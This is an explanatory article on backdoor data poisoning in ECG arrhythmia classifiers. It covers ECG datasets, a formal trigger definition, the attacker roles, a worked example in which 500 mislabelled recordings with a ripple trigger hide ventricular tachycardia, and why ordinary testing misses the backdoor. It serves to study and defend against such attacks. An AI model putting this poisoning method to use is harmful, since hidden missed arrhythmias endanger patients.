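# Backdoor triggers in medical signal models: how poisoned training data causes missed arrhythmias and how to detect it

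## ECG recordings, arrhythmias and the models that read them

A backdoor in a medical signal model is a rule, learned from tampered training data, that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a particular pattern appears in a recording. The model works as expected on recordings without the pattern, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. If the model screens heart recordings for dangerous rhythms, the most harmful wrong answer is usually "normal", because nobody calls the patient back.

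*FOUND-AF* (Taleshinosrati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that portable monitors, adhesive patches, bedside equipment and smartwatches now produce more heart recordings than clinicians can review, which gives clinics good reason to want models that read them. These models learn from large collections of past recordings, so anyone who can alter a collection can alter what a model learns.

### What an ECG records

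Each heartbeat starts with an electrical signal that spreads through the heart muscle. An electrocardiogram (ECG) measures the resulting small voltage differences on the skin, using electrodes on the chest and limbs. A lead is a view of this activity along one direction through the body, so a wave that stands out in one lead can be nearly flat in another. The standard clinical ECG has twelve leads and lasts ten seconds, while a smartwatch usually records a single lead. Single-lead monitoring often relies on lead II, measured between the right arm and the left leg, because it commonly shows all the waves clearly, according to *ECG for laboratory values* (Palanchuk, 2026).

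A computer stores each lead as a list of voltages measured at fixed intervals. The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second, in hertz (Hz). Ten seconds of twelve leads at 500 Hz produce 60,000 numbers. The tallest spike in a beat commonly reaches about 1 millivolt (mV), and the smallest wave about 0.1 to 0.2 mV.

The waves of a normal heartbeat appear in a fixed order. The P wave, a low rounded bump, comes first, as the two upper chambers of the heart (the atria) activate. The QRS complex, a sharp spike of roughly a tenth of a second, follows when the signal reaches the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump blood to the lungs and the body. The T wave, a broader bump, marks the ventricles' electrical recovery. The time from one QRS spike to the next is the RR interval, which gives the heart rate.

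The electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The voltages are some tens of microvolts, far smaller than those in an ECG. Models use EEGs to detect epileptic seizures, among other things.

### Three arrhythmias and the cost of missing them

An arrhythmia is a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. One example is the premature ventricular beat, which starts in the ventricles instead of the atria. It arrives early, without the usual P wave before it, and a pause often follows. Its QRS complex is wide and misshapen because the signal spreads slowly through muscle instead of travelling along the heart's fast conducting fibres. Many healthy people have such beats occasionally, and missing one does little harm. Missing thousands a day is more serious because very frequent premature beats can weaken the heart or be a sign of existing disease.

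Ventricular tachycardia is a run of at least three ventricular beats at more than 100 a minute. On the trace it looks like a rapid series of wide spikes, with no normal beats between them. The heart may pump too little blood, and the patient may faint. The rhythm can also break down into ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles only quiver and circulation stops. If the alarm is missed, the patient can die within minutes.

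In atrial fibrillation the atria fire chaotically. The P waves disappear and the RR intervals vary without any pattern, though each QRS complex may look normal. Taleshinosrati and colleagues describe it as the most common sustained arrhythmia in adults, with an estimated 33 million or more cases worldwide. It often comes and goes without symptoms, so many episodes go unnoticed until a serious complication occurs. The worst is stroke, which can happen when blood stagnates in the atria and forms a clot that travels to the brain. Drugs that prevent clots lower this risk considerably, so a patient whose ECG is wrongly classified as normal can miss out on effective treatment.

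### Noise and filters

Electrodes pick up more than the heart's signal. Mains electricity adds a fine ripple at 50 Hz or 60 Hz, depending on the country. Breathing and movement make the trace drift slowly up and down, which engineers call baseline wander. Tense muscles add irregular fuzz, and a loose or shifting electrode causes sudden jumps. The *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database* on PhysioNet, the public archive that hosts much of the open ECG data, holds half-hour recordings of baseline wander, muscle noise and electrode motion, taken from active volunteers with the electrodes placed so that the heartbeat did not show. According to its description, electrode motion is the most troublesome because it can look like an ectopic beat (one that starts in the wrong place, such as a premature ventricular beat) and simple filters do not easily remove it.

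Those filters work by frequency. A high-pass filter removes slow drift, a low-pass filter removes high-frequency noise, and a notch filter removes a narrow band around the mains frequency. The range kept varies between studies. Taleshinosrati and colleagues kept 0.5 to 30 Hz and added a notch at 50 Hz. *An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) kept frequencies up to about 50 Hz. Any such filter also lets through signals that don't come from the heart if they fall within the range it keeps.

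After filtering, both groups normalised the signals by shifting and rescaling them to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. This removes differences in overall signal strength between devices and patients. The network therefore receives heights relative to the rest of the recording instead of absolute voltages.

### How a network learns to read a recording

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers using adjustable weights. It takes in a recording and outputs a score for each possible label. During training, a loss function measures how far the scores are from the label someone gave the recording, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. It repeats this many times over the whole training set. Training doesn't check whether the labels are medically correct, so the network learns whatever features predict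 them.

Each layer therefore describes the recording with its own list of numbers, called a representation. Recordings that the network has learned to treat alike tend to have representations close together. When Taleshinosrati and colleagues projected the representations from one strong ECG model onto a plane, atrial fibrillation and normal rhythm formed largely separate regions in two of their four datasets. The regions overlapped more in a dataset of short single-lead recordings.

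A beat classifier receives a snippet of ECG with one heartbeat and classifies it by type. The usual scheme, which *ECG-LDC* (2026) follows, has five classes: normal, supraventricular ectopic (an abnormal beat from above the ventricles), ventricular ectopic, fusion (a blend of a normal and a ventricular beat) and unknown. A rhythm classifier receives a longer stretch, often ten seconds. One snippet is enough to show a premature ventricular beat, but atrial fibrillation shows largely in the spacing between beats, which a single snippet does not contain.

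Models also differ in whether they can assign more than one label to a recording. A single-label model picks one class per recording, so a higher score for "normal" lowers the probability of every other class. A multi-label model gives a separate yes or no for each finding, which is closer to how cardiologists write reports. Li and colleagues give the example of a recording with both a normal underlying rhythm and premature ventricular beats. In a multi-label model, a "yes" for normal rhythm does not by itself change the output for ventricular tachycardia to "no".

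The measure that matters most for missed arrhythmias is sensitivity, the share of recordings with a condition that the model reports as having it:

sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, can hide poor sensitivity. In the single-lead dataset that Taleshinosrati and colleagues used, 12.8% of the ten-second windows showed atrial fibrillation. A program that labeled every window "normal" would be right 87.2% of the time and find no cases. The weakest of their nine models reached 91.7% accuracy with a sensitivity of 57.4%, so it missed more than two in five of the windows with atrial fibrillation. The best reached 98.2% accuracy and 92.9% sensitivity. Models miss cases without any tampering, so a missed arrhythmia is not in itself evidence of a backdoor.

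### Four datasets

Much of the research draws on a few very unequal public datasets. The oldest is the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, first distributed in 1980. Moody and Mark (2005), in *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database*, report that a program marked the beats, then two cardiologists independently corrected every recording and settled disagreements by consensus. About half of the excerpts were chosen because they contain uncommon but clinically important arrhythmias, so the mix does not reflect ordinary patients. The roughly 110,000 labelled beats come from only 47 people. If researchers divide the beats at random, the same person's heartbeats end up in both the training and the test data, and the results look better than they would on people the model had not seen.

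ECG5000 is narrower still, with 5,000 heartbeats from one patient in PhysioNet's *BIDMC Congestive Heart Failure Database*, a set of day-long recordings from people with severe heart failure. A program assigned the labels. *ECGAN* (2023) uses the heart-failure recordings as an easy baseline, on the grounds that their patterns vary little. A result on ECG5000 can show that a method works in principle, but it is weak evidence that the method works for other patients.

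PTB-XL is much closer to clinical practice. Up to two cardiologists annotated each recording, choosing from 71 statements and often assigning several. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2022) report in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* that the ECG device's software wrote some of the original reports. They state that at least one person checked every recording in the two tenths of the data they recommend for validation and testing, but they give no such assurance for the rest. The dataset also has fields for noise, baseline drift and electrode problems.

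*MIMIC-IV-ECG* (Gow, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) provides about 800,000 recordings and the reports that the ECG machines generated. It links a little more than 600,000 of the recordings to cardiologists' reports, but the open files don't include the text of those reports, so a team that uses only those files trains its model on the machines' readings.

| Dataset | Contents | People | Origin | Sampling rate | Described by |
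|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH | 48 half-hour recordings, two leads | 47 | Boston, 1975–1979 | 360 Hz | Moody and Mark |
| ECG5000 | 5,000 single beats, 140 points each | 1 | Boston, heart-failure patient | 250 Hz in the original recording | *ECGAN* |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 ten-second recordings, twelve leads | 18,869 | Germany, 1989–1996 | 500 Hz | Wagner and colleagues |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | about 800,000 ten-second recordings, twelve leads | nearly 160,000 | one Boston medical centre, 2008–2019 | 500 Hz | Gow and colleagues |

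### Pooled data and reused encoders

Developers increasingly start from a pretrained encoder, a network already trained on a very large corpus to turn recordings into useful representations. Li and colleagues built one of the best known, ECGFounder, from the Harvard-Emory ECG Database, which then held 10.8 million recordings from 1.8 million people. The labels came from cardiologists and technicians, who could select categories in a commercial ECG program. Even experts rarely list every finding, so the training method had to allow for conditions that were present but unlabelled. The database has since grown to 11.6 million recordings from two hospital systems, in Boston and Atlanta, according to *Harvard-Emory ECG Database (HEEDB)*, an entry in ECGBench's catalogue of ECG datasets.

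Other encoders draw on more sources. Taleshinosrati and colleagues list HuBERT-ECG, trained on about 9.1 million recordings from eleven datasets in four countries, and ECG-JEPA, trained on ten corpora including PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG. Both learn without diagnoses, by predicting hidden parts of a signal in an abstract form. Miller and Futoma (2026) took a newer approach in *MS-ECG-FM*. Instead of using diagnostic labels, they trained an encoder to match each ECG with the patient's ECG, heart ultrasound, radiology and discharge reports.

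Pooling datasets often removes information about where a recording came from. ECGBench's *physionet cinc challenge 2021* describes a public collection of 88,253 recordings from several cohorts, with new file names and no patient identifiers, so a user cannot trace a recording back to a person. Pooling can also introduce accidental errors. According to ECGBench's *mimic iv ecg*, MIMIC-IV-ECG stores two of its twelve leads in the opposite order from every other twelve-lead dataset in the catalogue. A developer who matches leads by position when merging files will swap those two in about 800,000 recordings without seeing an error message.

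In federated learning, the developer never sees the recordings. Each hospital trains on its own data and sends only the changes in the model's weights to a central server. Akyol, Szeląg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices*, using ten simulated hospitals, each a portion of PTB-XL with between 27 and 2,045 recordings. Federated learning protects privacy but prevents the central party from inspecting the training data, and the researchers assumed that every participant was honest.

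Adapting an existing encoder takes little work. Li and colleagues replace the last layer with one that has an output for each label of the new task, then train either that layer alone or the whole network. *Towards Automated Diagnosis of Inherited Arrhythmias* (2026) retrained several public encoders in this way for inherited heart-rhythm disorders. Taleshinosrati and colleagues left all nine of their encoders unchanged and trained a small separate classifier on the representations. Some users have no copy of the encoder, because providers often offer encoders as an online service that returns only scores or representations (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, 2026).

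A hospital with a few hundred recordings can thus build on millions it has never seen, and its model inherits whatever the encoder learned from them. Even specialists find it hard to check which recordings an encoder was trained on. To confirm that their test recordings had not been used in pretraining, Taleshinosrati and colleagues had to rely on the encoders' original publications, some of which only partly disclose their data.

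## What a backdoor is and how it differs from other faults

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because the test recordings do not contain the trigger, the pattern that activates it. In an ECG, the trigger might be a small artificial bump or ripple.

### A formal definition

Let f be the trained model, x a recording and y its correct label. The attacker chooses a target label y*, here usually "normal", and a trigger function T, which takes a recording and returns it with the trigger added. A perfect backdoor meets two conditions:

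f(x) = y for recordings without the trigger

f(T(x)) = y* for recordings with the trigger

Real models make mistakes, so neither condition holds for every recording. In practice, the model only has to do about as well on ordinary recordings as an untampered model would. *CatBack* (2025), a paper on backdoors in models that read tables of data, describes the requirement this way. Researchers measure this with clean accuracy, the accuracy on recordings without the trigger. They measure the trigger's effect with the attack success rate, the share of recordings with the trigger that receive the target label.

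A trigger can work on every class or on only one, so a backdoor could hide atrial fibrillation without affecting the detection of ventricular tachycardia. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, also distinguishes these two kinds of trigger. In a multi-label model, each finding has its own output, so y* has to include a value for every finding.

An attacker who runs the training can pursue both conditions at once by minimising a loss with a clean part and a backdoor part:

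loss = average of ℓ(f(x), y) + λ × average of ℓ(f(T(x)), y*)

Here ℓ is the loss on a single recording, and λ sets how much the backdoor counts relative to the model's proper task. Someone who merely contributes data cannot put this formula into the developer's program, but can get much the same result. Suppose that a share ε of the training recordings carries the trigger and the label y*. This share is the poisoning rate. The ordinary training loss then becomes:

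loss = (1 − ε) × average loss on clean recordings + ε × average loss on poisoned recordings

Apart from a constant factor, this is the same two-part loss, with λ = ε / (1 − ε), or about 0.05 at a poisoning rate ε of 5%. The developer's own training program therefore trains the backdoor into the model along with everything else.

### Which recordings count as successes

The attack success rate should count only recordings that don't already belong to the target class. In the single-lead dataset from the previous section, 12.8% of the windows showed atrial fibrillation and 87.2% did not. Suppose an attacker adds a pattern meant to make a model answer "normal", but the model is untampered, reads every window correctly and ignores the pattern. It still answers "normal" for 87.2% of the windows, so the attack's success rate would be 87.2% if counted over all windows, but zero if counted over only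 those with atrial fibrillation.

Published measures of a backdoor's effect differ on whether they include inputs that already belong to the target class. *SoK* divides the number of backdoor activations by the number of inputs with the trigger, which doesn't in itself exclude those inputs. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) adds the trigger only to test samples from other classes. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023), which proposes a way to remove backdoors, also defines backdoor risk only over samples from other classes.

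Even the stricter count needs a baseline, because a model can miss arrhythmias without any trigger. The weakest model in the comparison by Taleshinosrati and colleagues missed 42.6% of the atrial fibrillation windows when no trigger was present, so a meaningless pattern would score about 42.6% on that model. A fair comparison uses the same recordings with and without the trigger.

### BadNets

The idea comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to read handwritten digits correctly unless a small mark appeared in the corner of the image. They then built a classifier for US traffic signs that misread stop signs with a sticker on them as speed limit signs. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point.

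"BadNets" uses a thought experiment to explain how a network can read road signs correctly but misread one with a sticker on it. An attacker could run two networks side by side, one that reads the sign and one that looks for the sticker, and let the second overrule the first. The customer usually fixes the design of the network, so the attacker can't add a second one. Instead, the attacker trains a single network on poisoned data to find weights that do both jobs.

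### Faults that resemble a backdoor

| Fault | Tampering during training | Alteration at the time of use | Result on ordinary test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Yes | Yes, the trigger | Close to normal |
| Adversarial example | No | Yes, a pattern computed from a model | Normal |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Yes | No | Clearly worse |
| Targeted poisoning | Yes | No | Close to normal, but wrong on a few chosen recordings |
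| Random label errors | No | No | Often somewhat worse |
| Shortcut | No | No | Often good, until the data come from somewhere else |

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model trained on clean data gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) tested this on a network that had won a 2017 competition for classifying single-lead ECGs as normal, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm or noise. Standard methods from image research left square steps in the trace that no heart would produce, so the team developed a method that makes only smooth changes. For recordings with atrial fibrillation, they tried to make the network answer "normal". After the alterations, the network misclassified 74% of the test recordings it had previously classified correctly.

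Two specialists compared altered recordings with their originals and judged that, on average, 246.5 of 250 pairs belonged to the same class. They correctly identified the altered recording in a pair 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. These alterations hide an arrhythmia as effectively as a backdoor might, but without changing the model. The attack also requires full knowledge of the network and a new calculation for each recording. *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (Medical Xpress, 2020) reported that the researchers thought the attack would be hard to repeat on data from a real device.

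In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) tested adversarial examples on real equipment. They computed short pulses, called "adversarial beats", that were meant to work on any heartbeat. In simulation, one pulse made the classifier report a supraventricular beat 65.4% of the time, and another made it report a ventricular beat 56.2% of the time. They then fed the pulses into the wired signal from a healthy volunteer's chest electrode, 40 times in each two-minute trial. The classifier reported only three to five extra abnormal beats per trial, fewer than the roughly twelve normal beats it misread per trial without interference. The experiment created false arrhythmias and did not hide real ones. Ono and colleagues expect that pulses with a different target class could hide real arrhythmias, but they did not test this.

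Adversarial beats closely resemble triggers because the same pulse works on every heartbeat. However, the attacker has to search for an adversarial pulse, whose shape depends on the weaknesses of a clean model. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the pattern first and trains the model to respond to it, so the pattern can be simple or inconspicuous. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models. They expect backdoors to remain a threat even if those bugs are fixed, because networks are meant to recognise particular features and treat them specially.

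*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes two aims of poisoning other than creating a backdoor. Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse on everything, for example by swapping many labels. A hospital would probably notice, because sensitivity and accuracy would fall on its own test set. Targeted poisoning makes the model fail on particular samples the attacker chose in advance, such as one patient's ECG. It leaves overall accuracy intact, as a backdoor does, but it has no trigger, so the attacker can't use it on a new patient.

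Random label errors are scattered across the data. A tired annotator who labels some atrial fibrillation "normal" does so whether or not a certain ripple is present, so the network has no pattern to link to the wrong answer. These errors usually make the model somewhat less accurate in general. Systematic errors can make a model miss a specific kind of arrhythmia without any attacker. If an ECG machine's software regularly misses that kind, a model trained on its readings will probably miss it too.

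Shortcuts are the hardest faults to distinguish from backdoors. A shortcut is an easy feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection to it. Suppose that a hospital records healthy outpatients on one device and cardiac patients on another, and that the first device leaves a faint hum. A network may learn to associate the hum with the label "normal" by the same process that creates a backdoor. Adding the hum to a dangerous recording could then cause the network to label it normal. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features without further assumptions about the attack. The two differ in how the feature got into the data, which the data alone may not show. Finding a suspicious feature therefore does not by itself show that someone planted it.

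### What different attackers control

A data contributor controls some of the recordings and perhaps their labels. In a pooled ECG collection, this could be one of the source hospitals or anyone able to edit its files. The contributor doesn't choose the network or the training program, but according to Cinà and colleagues, the BadNets approach requires virtually no knowledge of the model under attack. If cardiologists elsewhere assign the labels, the contributor is limited to clean-label poisoning, in which every altered recording keeps its correct label. According to NIST, clean-label poisoning typically requires more poisoned samples, but it is more realistic to assume that the attacker doesn't control the labels.

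Hired trainers have far more power, since they can add recordings, change labels, rewrite the loss or set the weights by hand. In the scenario that Gu and colleagues describe, the customer controls the network's design, holds a private test set, and rejects any model that falls short of an agreed accuracy on that set. This is a sensible check against poor work, but it does little against a backdoor because the trainer can meet the accuracy target and still deliver a tampered model.

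A supplier of pretrained models controls an encoder's weights but not the task that later users will train it for. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could survive retraining by retraining their backdoored US traffic-sign network on Swedish signs. With the trigger present, the new network's accuracy was 25% worse on average. The backdoor survived, but in this test it caused general errors rather than reliably steering the network to one chosen answer. For time series, *BadTime* (2025) credits an earlier method, BackTransfer, with planting backdoors in pretrained classifiers that carry over to later tasks. Hospitals that train only a small classifier on top of an unchanged encoder, as Taleshinosrati and colleagues did, also keep any backdoor the encoder contains.

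An attacker who can overwrite a finished model may not need its training data. *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a stored time-series classifier by someone who doesn't know what data it was trained on. The attacker makes substitute training data from an unrelated dataset, then trains the model further so that it keeps its old answers on clean signals but gives the target label on signals with the trigger. Across eight datasets and four network designs, the fixed trigger succeeded 86.3% of the time on average, while accuracy on clean signals fell from 81.8% to 73.9%.

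A drop of that size might well alert a careful buyer, but the drop varied widely around that average. On ECG5000, the set of heartbeats from a single patient, one network reached a success rate of 100% with the fixed trigger while its clean accuracy fell only from 94.2% to 93.9%. Another network's clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 81.6%. A third had a success rate of 100% with three of the five triggers, but its clean accuracy fell from 93.9% to exactly 58.4% each time, as would be expected if the model had started giving every beat the same label. Such a model is broken, and a high attack success rate means little unless clean accuracy also holds up.

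A participant in federated training controls its own recordings and the weight changes it sends to the server. It takes part in many rounds but never sees the other hospitals' data. The server can't inspect the participant's recordings, which makes a backdoor attack easier to conceal. But honest participants keep changing the shared model, and NIST reports that most backdoors planted this way fade unless the malicious participants take part regularly.

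### The trigger must also reach the patient's recording

When a patient's recording lacks the trigger, a backdoored model gives the same answer as an untampered model, or close to it. For the attack to work on an ECG, someone or something must also put the trigger into a particular patient's trace. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the data at the time of use.

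*ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2020) considers two ways to alter a recording, and either could also be used to insert a backdoor trigger. The first is to change the digital file. For example, a cardiologist might do this to deceive an insurer, or a hacker might intercept the data between a wearable patch and an online service. The second is to disturb the measurement itself with electromagnetic signals from near the patient. Chen and colleagues lacked the equipment for this and only simulated it.

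Ono and colleagues consider who would have both access to the monitor and a reason to attack it. Patients handle the monitor and might want a normal result to avoid the cost of treatment. Hospital staff can reach it before and after use, but the motive Ono's group suggests for them, billing for unnecessary procedures, would require false alarms, not missed arrhythmias. Insurers and pharmacies have money at stake but little physical access, so they would need an accomplice. Han and colleagues add that somebody might want to bias the results of a clinical trial. For example, a company testing a drug that disturbs the heart's rhythm would gain if the software missed those disturbances.

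Device makers have the most extensive access, and an attacker who tampered with devices at that level would not need to approach each patient. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for brain-computer interfaces, describes how attackers can alter circuits or built-in software during manufacture, shipping or a routine update. These changes can stay inactive until a particular condition occurs. A recorder altered this way could in principle add a trigger to many patients' signals. If its manufacturer also supplied training recordings, one party would control both the recordings and the trigger.

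The need for access at the time of use limits the threat considerably. An attacker who can rewrite the digital file could replace it with a healthy person's ECG, and one who can edit the final report doesn't need to deceive a model. However, Chen and colleagues note that ECGs are nearly as individual as fingerprints, so a system that compares a new recording with the patient's earlier ones could catch a swap. A backdoor trigger leaves the patient's own heartbeat in place. It also requires no calculation on the spot and no knowledge of the model's weights, whereas Ono and colleagues concluded that their attack would need an insider who knows the weights. A backdoor is therefore most useful to an attacker who has plenty of time to tamper with the training but only brief or crude access to the patient's signal. Even then, a specialist who looks at the trace may recognise the arrhythmia.

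A backdoor can also go off by accident, without anyone having access, if ordinary noise happens to resemble the trigger. A later section discusses this case.

### Documented incidents

NIST's list of documented real-world poisoning attacks includes no medical case. In the listed cases, users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016, attackers sent mass mailings to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted manipulated samples to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software. All three systems kept learning from what the public submitted. An ECG model that a developer trains once on a fixed collection is harder to poison this way, but attackers can still reach it through the pooled collections and shared encoders used to build it.

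The list dates from March 2025 and gives only a few examples, so it can't rule out a medical case. A successful attack might also go unnoticed. Tay's offensive messages were public within hours, but a missed arrhythmia caused by a backdoor would look like any other unless someone examined the recording and the model together.

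## How poisoned labels teach a model to miss an arrhythmia

A hypothetical example shows how a backdoor forms. A model is trained on 100,000 ECGs to tell ventricular tachycardia from normal rhythm. Of these, 10,000 show tachycardia and are labelled correctly. The other 90,000 are labelled "normal", including 5,000 from one hospital. Among those 5,000 are 500 recordings of tachycardia that someone at the hospital mislabelled as "normal" after adding a faint ripple to each as a trigger.

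| Group | Recordings | Tachycardia | Trigger | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled tachycardias | 10,000 | Yes | No | "tachycardia" |
| Real normal recordings | 89,500 | No | No | "normal" |
| Poisoned recordings | 500 | Yes | Yes | "normal" |

This example assumes that the hospital also supplied some of the correctly labelled tachycardias. Otherwise, every recording from its machines would be labelled "normal", and the model could use a hum from those machines as a shortcut just as well as the ripple.

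### The same 500 errors without a trigger

Without the ripple, the 500 mislabeled tachycardias would be ordinary label errors. They would make up 4.8% of the corpus's 10,500 tachycardias, and nothing in the signal would distinguish them from the rest. The model would do best by giving every tachycardia a 95.2% probability of being one. That is well above 50%, so it would classify them all as tachycardias, including the 500.

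Training settles at 95.2% because the correct and wrong labels balance there. With the usual loss for classifiers, each recording pushes the model's score towards its own label, with a strength equal to the probability the model still gives to the other answer. At 95.2%, each of the 10,000 correctly labelled recordings pushes the score up by 0.048, and each of the 500 wrongly labelled ones pushes it down by 0.952. Each group's pushes total about 476, so the score stops changing. A large network may also memorise some of the 500 individually, but that usually has little effect on its answer for a new patient.

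*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a very simple classifier with two equally large classes. According to its formula, if the classifier starts with a sensitivity of 95% and 4.8% of the positive cases get the wrong label, with no trigger, sensitivity falls by only about one percentage point.

In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) tested label errors on real genetic data. They trained a classifier to recognise harmful variants of BRCA1, a gene that affects cancer risk, and flipped the labels of randomly chosen variants in one region of the gene. They then measured the probability that the classifier scores a harmful variant above a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. For that region, the probability fell from 0.849 to 0.826 with 10% of the labels flipped, and to 0.817 with 20%. With every label in the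 region flipped, it fell to 0.415, which is worse than guessing, but it fell only to 0.791 in a region with untouched labels. Because the errors were no longer scattered, a variant's region perfectly predicted whether its label was wrong, and the classifier could learn the errors as a rule.

### How the trigger turns errors into an exception

A trigger lets the model learn a separate rule for the 500 poisoned recordings. Only these recordings activate the part of the network that responds to the ripple, and all of them push its effect towards "normal". The 10,000 correctly labelled tachycardia recordings do not contain the ripple, so they do not counteract this push.

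The model can now fit both groups by learning to predict tachycardia unless the ripple is present. Classifiers usually add up evidence as log-odds, where 0 means a probability of 50%, +3 about 95% and −3 about 5%. If the signs of tachycardia contribute +3 and the ripple contributes −6, a tachycardia with the ripple ends up at −3, and the model classifies it as normal.

Learning this exception reduces the loss considerably. Before the model learns it, the 500 recordings account for about three quarters of the loss on all tachycardias, although they are less than a twentieth of the total. Once the model has learned it, the 500 recordings also stop lowering the score of the other 10,000. A backdoor can therefore harm ordinary performance less than the same number of random label errors would.

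Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) show this mathematically for simple classifiers in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. If the trigger has zero strength, the poisoned samples are plain label errors, and each cancels out a correctly labeled sample. As the trigger gets stronger, the poisoned samples move away from the clean ones and interfere with them less, so accuracy on clean data rises. A deep image network behaved the same way in their experiments.

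*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* compared the two kinds of tampering on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, at poisoning rates of 5% to 20%. Flipped labels alone visibly lowered accuracy. With a trigger, accuracy on clean images changed by at most 1.2 percentage points for the digits and fell by at most 3.3 points for the clothing, while the attack success rate ranged from 96.7% to 100%. Even logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, learned the trigger, so the attack does not require a large or sophisticated model.

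### Why testing misses it

Suppose that the finished model catches 95% of tachycardias without the trigger, and that the trigger hides 90% of those it would otherwise catch. Suppose also that one tachycardia in 1,000 carries the trigger once the model is in use. Then:

overall sensitivity = 0.95 × (1 − 0.001 × 0.9) = 94.9%

sensitivity for the affected patients = 0.95 × (1 − 0.9) = 9.5%

This 90% excludes tachycardias that the model would have missed anyway. The attack success rate over all tachycardias with the trigger is 90.5%.

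Overall sensitivity falls by less than 0.09 percentage points. On a test set of 1,000 tachycardias, chance typically moves the result by about 0.7 points. The hospital would need to test roughly 260,000 tachycardias for the drop to be twice the typical chance variation. If nobody has put the trigger into the test recordings, the measured sensitivity does not drop.

A backdoored model can even score higher than an untampered one on a test set split off from the poisoned corpus. One fifth of the corpus would contain about 100 poisoned recordings, all labelled "normal". The backdoored model would classify about 90 of them as normal, matching the labels. An untampered model would correctly classify about 95 of them as tachycardia, but these answers would be scored as errors. If the models performed equally on all other recordings, the backdoored model would score about 0.4 percentage points higher.

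*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared accuracy on clean and partly poisoned validation images and found a minimal gap. The choice of trigger strongly affected the attack's success but had very little effect on the models' accuracy.

Seddik and Seddik's theory suggests one reason to report sensitivity separately from accuracy. In their classifier, the larger effects of poisoning on the two classes cancel out, so clean accuracy changes only with the square of the poisoned share. A small share can therefore cause a small loss of sensitivity and an equal gain on normal recordings, while clean accuracy stays almost the same.

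### Why models often learn triggers early

*End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) argues that the backdoor part of the training loss is generally easier to learn than the clean part. Tachycardias differ in rate, width and shape from patient to patient, while a simple trigger looks much the same every time and always comes with the same label.

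Jiang and colleagues observed that a few channels in the layers nearest the input respond to almost every poisoned sample, and that later layers amplify the response. A shallow network can learn such features quickly. The loss on poisoned samples therefore tends to fall early, and some defences use this early drop to find them.

A model tends to learn poisoned samples early, but some clean samples are also easy to learn. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that after training, some clean samples have a loss as low as that of poisoned samples, so no fixed loss threshold separates the two groups exactly.

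Loss patterns found on balanced image data may also look different in an ECG corpus dominated by normal recordings. Image benchmarks often have classes of equal size, but in the invented corpus nine recordings in ten carry the target label, "normal". A network soon learns that this label is usually right, so it gives the poisoned recordings their assigned label without using the trigger. Their loss would rise when the network started to recognise tachycardia, and only later fall.

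### Poisoning with correct labels

A cardiologist who reread the 500 poisoned recordings would find tachycardia under a "normal" label. Clean-label poisoning avoids this contradiction because the attacker adds the ripple to recordings that are normal and leaves their labels unchanged. The model may still learn to associate the ripple with "normal", and later label a tachycardia that contains the ripple as normal.

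This teaches the model much less about the ripple, though, because a normal recording already contains enough evidence for its label. If the model gives the recording a 99% probability of being normal, the recording's push on the ripple's effect is only 0.01, compared with about 0.95 for a mislabelled tachycardia. The model also never sees the ripple together with tachycardia during training, so it doesn't learn which should determine the label. When the ripple appears in a patient's tachycardia, it has to outweigh strong evidence of the arrhythmia.

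Simple versions also struggle in experiments on other data. According to *Checkerboard* (2026), earlier attacks that add a fixed trigger to correctly labelled samples are much less effective when the attacker can alter only a few. Many of the more effective attacks use computation to design the trigger, but *Checkerboard* reports that this isn't always necessary, so the weakness of simple methods is limited reassurance. Correcting labels does nothing against this kind of poisoning because the labels are already correct.

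### How much poison is needed

Published poisoning rates are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. The 500 poisoned recordings are 0.5% of the invented corpus, 0.56% of everything labelled "normal", 4.8% of all tachycardias and 10% of the normal-labelled recordings from that one hospital. Truong and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 10% for their main experiments on flower photographs, but this is 10% of the target class, or about 2% of all training images.

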